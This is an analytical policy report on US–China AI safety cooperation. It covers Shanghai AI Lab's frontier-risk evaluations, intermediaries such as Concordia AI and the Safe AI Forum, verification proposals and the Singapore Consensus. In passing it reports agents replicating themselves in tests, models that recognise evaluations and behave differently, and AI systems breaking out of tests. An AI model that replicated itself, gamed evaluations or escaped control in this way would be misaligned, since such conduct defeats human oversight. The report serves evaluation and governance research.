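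In biology, two models beat human experts at finding faults in written laboratory protocols. The experts scored 38.4 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for o4-mini and 44.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

To test self-replication, the researchers put an agent in charge of an overloaded online service and let it start more copies of itself. Qwen-2.5-72B exceeded three copies in every run, but the Claude models never did. The researchers warned that such comparisons were imperfect because an open-weight model has to copy its own parameter files, while a model that runs on its developer's servers can skip that step.

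### What remained different from Western practice

AI Frontiers calls the analysis a significant step for China but considers Chinese work on evaluation far less mature than British or American work. Although the Shanghai tests used British software, they differed from the most thorough Western tests in several ways.

The biggest difference was probably access. The British and American institutes had tested o1 before its release, whereas the laboratory could use proprietary models, such as Claude and GPT, only through their developers' online services, as any customer could. The laboratory ran most of the open-weight models on its own computers, but it lacked the computing power to run DeepSeek's, so it used an online service for those.

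The researchers also relied on automated tests to judge biological risk. They acknowledged that the most direct method would be an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Casper and Mindermann report that some AI developers have run such studies on planning biological attacks. Four of the laboratory's biology tests were designed for models with software tools, but the researchers ran them without them. They advised readers to treat those results with caution, and the scores probably understate what the models could do.

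The main finding, that no model had crossed a red line, is weaker than it sounds. In the chapters on cyberattacks and self-replication, the researchers wrote that current tests were not realistic enough to judge this, and that the final decision would need human experts. They were also more cautious in the cyberattack chapter than in the summary, writing that they could not rule out that some frontier models had crossed the yellow line.

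That chapter also contains a mistake. Its conclusion gives CyBench scores of 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but its table shows 10 percent for V3 and 25 percent for R1. A translator who worked only from the conclusion would wrongly tell readers that V3 was the more dangerous model.

A later edition, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five of the seven risks. The researchers added more complex cyberattack scenarios, studied what goes wrong when agents expand their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks. They left out biology and chemistry, so the edition has no results on biological misuse, one of the two dangers the London signatories chose to focus on.

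### What Concordia AI contributed

Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, and its technical staff contributed to the 2025 analysis. The laboratory published the analysis under its own name, but AI Frontiers credits both organisations.

The laboratory could have obtained Inspect without any of this, because anyone can download it. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of publishing test software than for that of intermediaries. Concordia AI's contribution to the risk categories may matter more in the long run, because even with good software, a laboratory won't test for deception if nobody there has thought of it. But the laboratory's researchers could also have read similar frameworks that Western developers had already published.

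### Which subjects rivals could share most safely

Bucknall and colleagues point out that rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. To find out where AI safety might offer similar opportunities, the researchers considered four dangers:

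- Faster progress everywhere. Some safety research also makes models more capable or easier to sell.
- An advantage for the rival. A country that is behind could use the joint work, or the knowledge and equipment that come with it, to catch up.
- Leaked secrets. To estimate how much damage AI-enabled hackers could do to a country's infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know its weak points.
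- Sabotage. A partner could hide a flaw in shared software, or misuse computers that the other side had provided.

They then judged four areas of research against these dangers, and considered verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the areas within each pair, and they stressed that rivals need not avoid the harder two.

Verification scored well mainly because each side can limit a check to facts it is willing to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in an AI data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find such flaws.

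Protocols include safety frameworks, rules for reporting AI incidents and standards for protecting a model's parameters. Cooperation on them is fairly safe because the participants mostly write down what everyone already knows. The main problem is that governments and companies often try to shape international standards in their own favour.

Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, which often have other uses. A computer cluster for safety research could also train a more dangerous model. But the researchers make an exception for general test software such as Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which they think is unlikely to reveal sensitive information.

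The researchers rated evaluation work as riskiest when it included elicitation, tests that involve security secrets, or joint exercises in which one side needs access to the other's models or systems. They saw little risk in writing benchmarks together.

The four areas are too broad to guide an intermediary on their own. Published benchmarks and Inspect belong to the two harder areas, yet they reached Shanghai without any obvious harm. A hardware device for verification belongs to an easier area, but it could require a company to explain how its chips work. An intermediary would do better to check each proposal for the four dangers, which is roughly how the researchers treat their examples.

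The paper has two other limits. It assesses only the dangers of cooperation and leaves the benefits to later research, so the safest subject could turn out to be the least useful. Also, all 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and a group of Chinese researchers might have listed different dangers, such as standards that favour American companies. The authors include Siddiqui and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum and Yoshua Bengio, who convenes its dialogues, so they are more sympathetic to cooperation than many American officials.

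### Whether testing know-how helps make dangerous models

The main objection to sharing evaluation methods is that anyone who learns how testers get the best performance out of a model on a dangerous task could use the same methods to make a model better at that task. Bucknall and colleagues accept this and call these elicitation techniques particularly sensitive.

A good test can help too, even without any techniques. Someone who wants to build a model that is good at cyberattacks needs a way to measure progress, and a reliable cyberattack benchmark provides one.

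The benefits would also be uneven, because a developer that is behind has more to learn than the leader does. An American official who supports chip controls to preserve the American lead would have little reason to let American testers teach Chinese ones.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest working on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Cooperation would be especially useful for testing in many languages, which no country can easily do alone. Testers could also share software without sharing the dangerous test questions, or use a secure environment that keeps the questions private.

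This reply answers the objection for most of what testers do, but not for the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks. A joint test for biased content won't show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Testing for that requires good elicitation, which, under this reply, testers mostly still shouldn't share.

Refusing to share is also risky, because a Chinese developer that tests its model badly may wrongly conclude that the model is safe and publish its weights. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a weak test in China could create a danger in other countries.

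Testers could partly solve this problem by reporting how hard they tried without describing their methods. They could state how many hours they spent, how many attempts they allowed and whether outside experts took part. A regulator could then judge whether to trust a low score, while a would-be attacker would learn almost nothing. Intermediaries could easily pass this information on, and could press laboratories that leave it out to provide it.

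Western testers could also examine a Chinese open-weight model themselves and privately tell its developer what they found. An intermediary that both sides trust could help get any warning to the right person. Because this works only after release, it is most useful for improving the next model.

### The case for working on verification

In *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (Zhao, 2026), Siddiqui gave his personal views on where the field should go. He argued that any future agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI would depend on trustworthy verification, because the two countries trust each other so little. He also thought rivals could work on verification at fairly low risk and with large potential gains.

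Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua's security centre, makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* and criticises the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. During the Cold War, governments checked on each other with satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections without waiting for trust, and Dong wants AI researchers to do the same.

Dong proposes that testers check a model's most worrying abilities before release. After release, the system would record which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, in a form that nobody could alter unnoticed. Cryptography could let a developer prove these facts to outsiders without revealing the model's parameters or data.

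Dong's reasons are partly political. Like other Chinese critics, Dong suspects that American safety standards also protect American companies from competition. Tests that anyone can repeat would make such bias easier to detect. They would also address Washington's complaint that Chinese safety pledges lack outside checks.

Dong admits that verification can't take the politics out of testing, because people would still argue about where to set the red lines and where the test data came from. Models also change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so verification would have to be continuous, and both countries would have to help design it.

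Verification can't solve the elicitation problem either. A cryptographic record could prove that a particular model scored 10 on a particular test, but not that the testers had tried hard enough to bring out its full ability.

The tools are also at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues note that methods for mathematically proving that a system meets its specification are badly underdeveloped for language models, and that ways to check how much computing power a developer has used are still new. Verification may seem safe to discuss partly because there are few working tools to steal or misuse. As the tools improve, companies and governments may become more protective of them.

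Siddiqui also wants joint tests that include countries outside the existing network of institutes, such as exercises by Singapore, China and Britain. These would aim to build shared capacity and a common vocabulary for AI risks. The proposal is more ambitious than the London signatories' request the following month, which left each leading country to build its own testing capacity.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks of evaluators

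A meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 produced the most detailed recent list of testing problems on which Chinese and Western experts agree. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of the British institute, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They took part as individuals, so the text doesn't commit their employers.

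An intermediary had a clearer role here than in the transfer of Inspect. Brian Tse sat on the steering committee. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was a lead writer with Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, and Kwan Yee Ng helped coordinate the writing and run the secretariat. Concordia AI's staff therefore helped decide how to word a text that testers from both countries would support.

Casper and Mindermann set out several priorities for evaluation:

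- Better benchmarks. Researchers should document them properly, make sure others can repeat the results, and cover more languages.
- Tests that models can't recognise. Some models now notice when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, which makes good results hard to trust.
- More reliable elicitation. Current tests usually show only the least harm a model could do.
- Practical thresholds. Developers need to know when an ability becomes an unacceptable risk, and even competitors may gain from sharing their thresholds.
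- Uplift studies. These should measure how much a model really helps someone who wants to cause harm.
- Secure ways to test. Outside evaluators need deeper access to models, and developers need to protect their trade secrets.

The list goes further than the earlier paper on rivals. Casper and Mindermann include risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest and cite Bucknall and colleagues, who had put evaluations among the harder subjects. Casper and Mindermann also call better tests of dangerous abilities a shared global interest that may become critical within months. Even if they are right about the urgency, the techniques are no safer to share. Their advice to document elicitation procedures also conflicts with the need to keep some techniques secret. Testers could publish how much effort they put into elicitation and show the full procedure only to the few people who need it.

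A proposed "double-blind" system for secure testing would hide the model's parameters from the evaluators and their choice of tests from the developer. A British institute could then use its private questions on an unreleased Chinese model, or a Chinese institute could do the same with an American one. According to Casper and Mindermann, researchers know that secure testing is possible, but engineers still have to build efficient systems, and few organisations use what already exists.

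An intermediary could help the two sides agree on who runs a system for testing an unreleased model with private questions, and on what happens to the results. The developer would still have to consent, and both governments probably would have to as well. Engineers from both countries would also have to inspect the system, because neither side would trust its questions or model to a machine that only the other side understood.

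## How independent and how accurate the intermediaries are

Outsiders can't see most of what an intermediary does, because they don't attend its private meetings and few of them can read the Chinese sources. They have to judge it by its funders, the limits Chinese law puts on it, the people it invites and how accurate its published claims turn out to be.

### Who pays for the work

The Safe AI Forum's known funders are American foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants, totalling $1,167,513, for its work on AI policy. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, which uses the Forum's legal name, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues. These grants total about $1.6 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Open Philanthropy. The Forum may have other donors.

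According to the dialogues' website, IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The promise is useful because employees of Zhipu and Anthropic have signed statements that ask governments to regulate their industry. It doesn't cover money from governments or from individuals who own shares in AI companies.

Tax filings add little so far. FAR.AI handled the Forum's money until 2025, so its accounts cover the Beijing and Venice dialogues of 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, which summarises the filing for that year, gives revenue of $24.3 million and expenses of $8.6 million for the whole charity. These totals don't show what a dialogue costs. The Forum's own returns will show its income and spending, but American charities are allowed to leave donors' names off the public copy.

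Less is public about Concordia AI's funding. The profiles of Tse by SCAI and other hosts don't say who pays for the organization, which could rely on grants, fees or both. If it earns fees, their source matters because its monitoring platform scores Google's models and its staff have briefed Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that a company has paid for a better score, but a published list of clients and donors would remove the doubt.

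Open Philanthropy also gave $2.5 million to GovAI, where Heide used to work and where Tse was still an affiliate in April 2025. The two founders' ties to GovAI don't show that Open Philanthropy supports Concordia AI.

The Forum's funding fits the complaint about wealthy Western donors much better than the complaint about Beijing, but the record does not cover support in kind. Government-backed institutions co-hosted the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai and may have paid for rooms, meals or travel.

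### What Chinese law allows

Under China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations, in force since January 2017, a foreign nonprofit that wants to hold a conference in China has two main options. It can register an office with the police, which requires an approved Chinese sponsor, or it can run a temporary activity for up to a year with a Chinese partner, such as a state body or public institution. The partner obtains any approvals and notifies the police at least 15 days beforehand. Other rules, which might cover a scientists' meeting, govern exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities and scientific institutions.

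The organisers' accounts of the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues name the hosts but don't specify the legal route used to hold the meetings. The Forum would have needed a willing Chinese institution whichever route it used. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes all three of the Forum's hosts in China (the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute) as state-backed laboratories and founding members of CnAISDA. The Forum's meetings in China have therefore depended entirely on members of one government-supported network. This gives the hosts a veto over the next meeting, though it doesn't make the Forum anyone's agent.

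Concordia AI falls under domestic rules. A Chinese nonprofit usually needs a government body to sponsor its registration, which is one reason many groups with a social purpose register as companies instead. The 2017 law still affects Concordia AI's funding, because an overseas organisation, such as a foundation, must register or give notice before paying others to carry out activities in mainland China.

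The 2017 law bans overseas groups from harming China's security or national unity and from "political activities", which it does not define, and it has no list of forbidden AI topics. The questions that Chinese developers use to test their chatbots are a better guide to what is sensitive. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined sample questions written with help from a body that played a key role in drafting the official testing standard. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". A Beijing organisation that tested whether models censor these subjects would in effect be criticising the standard.

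Neither intermediary seems to raise such subjects much. Concordia AI's newsletter headlines from May to October 2026 included topics such as open-weight models, cyberattacks, export controls and jobs, but not censorship, surveillance or the Chinese army. None of the five red lines from the Beijing dialogue concerns what a government may do to its own people with AI. The China Media Project cites a writer on AI safety who counts this among the catastrophic risks, because AI could help authoritarian governments control information and shape public opinion.

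Criticising Chinese companies seems safer than raising political subjects, since Concordia AI often publishes such criticism. The organisers may also avoid political subjects by choice, because opening a dialogue with Xinjiang would probably prevent them from holding another in China.

The limits on intermediaries could change. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment article argues that the Communist Party uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. If so, intermediaries would have less freedom as Chinese models improved, just when foreigners had more reason to ask about those models. In 2026 the Chinese authorities still welcomed exchanges, at least on approved subjects.

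Working from a third country avoids some of this. Sun argues in *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding* that a group in neutral Singapore can do things that neither Chinese nor American organisations can do directly. The project had raised $12,365 of the $20,000 it wanted, so this argument has had little testing. The Forum's dialogues in Venice and London were also outside the 2017 law's jurisdiction, though the Chinese participants still had employers at home.

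### Who comes to the dialogues

The dialogues' website lists 47 people who signed at least one of the first three statements. Eight of them, not counting the organisers, signed all three. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The other four were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Dawn Song of Berkeley. This stable core helps because people who know each other can start debating sooner, but it also means that each new statement comes partly from people who signed the last one.

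Few company leaders take part. The Beijing dialogue had the most, including Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody on the list of 47 worked for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie study *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024). The Chinese developer that the dialogues have had most contact with was thus already fairly willing to talk.

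The shortage of executives is probably less serious on the Chinese side. Sheehan points out that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, because they fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives dominate the American debate. The Chinese professors at a meeting are therefore more likely than the American ones to include people who help write the rules.

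Nobody on the list held a post in an army or a security agency, although such agencies strongly influence Chinese AI policy. According to Concordia AI, the technical standards group that Zhou Bowen chairs has vice-chairs from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national cybersecurity emergency team and a state centre that evaluates information security. These bodies will help decide how Chinese developers test their models. They may hear the scientists' ideas through Zhou, who attended the Shanghai dialogue. At the group's first meeting, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, as the Venice signatories had.

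The dialogues also lack people who think the danger is far off, such as Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese laboratory. Sheehan calls him the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that an AI system that kept improving itself would by default bring catastrophe, but in July 2024 he described human-level AI as a distant possibility. He isn't among the 47, and the organisers don't say whether they invited him. He could have given the others the view of someone whom China's leaders consult and who doesn't think the problem urgent.

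Organizers of a meeting on how to prevent a catastrophe can reasonably invite people who think one is possible. But a consensus statement from such a meeting is evidence only that worried scientists in both countries agree, not that the worry is common in China. A Western official who quotes the Beijing red lines as "the Chinese view" is reading too much into them.

### Three claims about Chinese AI safety

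Brian Tse's 2025 essay for *Time* makes several factual claims that outside researchers have also studied. Some of those researchers have ties to the dialogues. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement soon after Sheehan's study appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies, signed the Oxford statement. The most critical researchers, Kyle Chan and the China Media Project's Alex Colville, are not listed as signatories.

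Tse wrote in *Op-Ed*, the newsletter's reprint of the essay's opening, that AI safety "has become a political priority in China". As evidence, he cited Xi Jinping's warning to the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks and a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.

Sheehan had already found signs of this in 2024. That July the Party's leaders called for systems to oversee AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, drugs and biosecurity. Because they addressed AI-generated content in another section, Sheehan concluded that they had large-scale dangers in mind rather than objectionable chatbot output. The emergency plan also has substance. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a proposal for Chinese safety rules, explains that "emergency response" in official Chinese usage covers more than reacting after the event.

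Still, official signals were mixed. Sheehan notes that the government's explainer on the July decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but none of the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. Chinese policy advisers often repeat the Party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. When AI Frontiers examined CnAISDA, the association had no Chinese-language website, which suggests its founders were thinking mainly of a foreign audience.

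In September 2026 Chan saw limited but real signs that Beijing was taking large-scale AI threats more seriously. Xi had mentioned "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at the internet regulator had warned of "extreme loss of control" after AI systems broke out of American tests. Tse's claim is therefore better supported now than when he made it. It is selective because he doesn't say where frontier risk ranks among the government's other worries, although his own staff later reported that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control fairly low.

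Chan also slightly overstates the contrast between the countries. He writes that founders of Chinese AI companies don't call superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity, as OpenAI's Sam Altman once did. That is fair, but Zhang Peng, Zhipu's founder, signed a statement aimed at preventing catastrophic and even existential risks.

The intermediaries' reasoning is weakest when they infer prospects for cooperation from Chinese concern about AI risks, because the dispute over a slowdown showed that concern doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. For example, the summary of a 2024 podcast with Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, also called *The State of AI Safety in China*, says that Chinese officials and researchers know the risks and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible".

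In the same passage, Tse wrote that Chinese regulators require safety assessments of generative AI before deployment and had recently removed over 3,500 products that broke the rules. He didn't say there what was wrong with the products.

The China Media Project confirms that to launch a model legally, a developer must file it with the internet regulator and pass the regulator's standards. Under the standard that took effect in November 2025, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and update it monthly. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

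The project also tested three chatbots approved for use in China, asking each in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. Tse's claim is accurate but misleading as an argument for taking AI catastrophe seriously, because an American reader of *Time* might wrongly imagine regulators checking whether a model could help someone make a virus. The same applies to his statistic that China issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years, since this standard was presumably one of them.

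The China Media Project goes too far in the other direction. It infers that China's voluntary safety commitments also put political security first, because ten of the 17 companies that signed them had helped with the standard. But a company can obey the censors and still test whether its model helps with cyberattacks. A few questions to three chatbots show that the censorship works, and little about how their developers handle other dangers. The article concedes that some of the 31 risks match international ones, and that scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risk.

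Tse wrote that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. The figure probably comes from Concordia AI, which counts such papers for its yearly reports. Sheehan also found this research increasing, so it probably is growing, but he gave no count to confirm how fast. He added that most of the work came from universities and that China's leading AI companies published relatively little.

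Publishing more papers does not necessarily make products safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute averages the grades of seven experts. The indicators for "current harms" include safety benchmarks, privacy and incidents, and those for "risk assessment" cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

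| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms but failed on risk assessment. This is roughly what Chan's account predicts, because Chinese rules concentrate on present harms to users and society. The institute says that the two companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. That gives Tse some support, since the rules evidently do make companies act. But none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, and all three failed on "existential safety", as did the other companies outside the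 top three.

DeepSeek's grade had fallen from a D to an F since the previous edition, in winter 2025, and Z.ai's from a D to a D-. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* had already criticized DeepSeek for publishing its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing.

These grades partly depend on how much each company discloses. The experts relied on public documents and a survey, which Z.ai answered but DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't, so a company that tested carefully and published nothing would still score badly. xAI and Mistral also failed, and the institute calls inadequate safety a global problem, so the results don't support critics who cite them as proof that China is uniquely careless. Three of the seven experts, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Zeng Yi, have signed statements at the dialogues. Zeng runs a safety institute in Beijing, and the panel still failed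 DeepSeek, though the individual experts' grades are confidential.

Concordia AI's reporting on company practice, including its count of developers that publish safety results, agrees with the institute's more than the *Time* essay might suggest. Tse's staff are generally more careful than Tse is when he writes for a broad American audience, so the newsletter is a better place to start for a reader who wants to know what Chinese companies do.

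### What the intermediaries could publish

The simplest safeguard is to publish a list of funders. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the dangers of Chinese AI, that it names all its donors on its website every year. Both intermediaries could do the same and also list their clients and what their hosts contribute.

Safe AI Forum could also publish its criteria for inviting people and the number who declined, without naming them. It has already described the method behind its newsletter. Its *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* lists the main sources as government filings, standards, laboratories' releases and industry news, and states that the views are the individual authors' own.

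Bilingual texts let readers check a translation. The mismatches between the English and Chinese London statements show that someone who worked on neither version should compare the two before publication. Concordia AI could help readers most by printing the original Chinese sentence beside each claim about an official rule and saying whether the rule concerns banned content, cybersecurity or frontier risk. If Tse had labelled the assessments in his essay that way, the China Media Project would have had much less to object to.

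| Safeguard | Safe AI Forum | Concordia AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published funding | Partly. Two foundations list their grants, and the dialogues' website rules out money from AI labs | Profiles of its founder name no funders |
| Published methods | Describes its newsletter's sources, but not how it chooses participants | Explains how it counts papers and which benchmarks it runs |
| Bilingual texts | Publishes the dialogues' statements in English and Chinese | Prints the Chinese names of people and institutions in its newsletter |
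| Named authors | Says that its newsletter's views belong to individual authors | Names the authors of most newsletter items |

Disclosing donors would probably do more harm to Concordia AI than to the Forum. Chinese critics already suspect that AI safety work serves American interests, so a list that included foreign donors could hurt Concordia AI in Beijing even if it reassured readers in Washington. A list of Chinese donors would have the opposite effect. Concordia AI could start by publishing its total income and the share from each country, which would give both capitals some information about its funding without identifying any donor.
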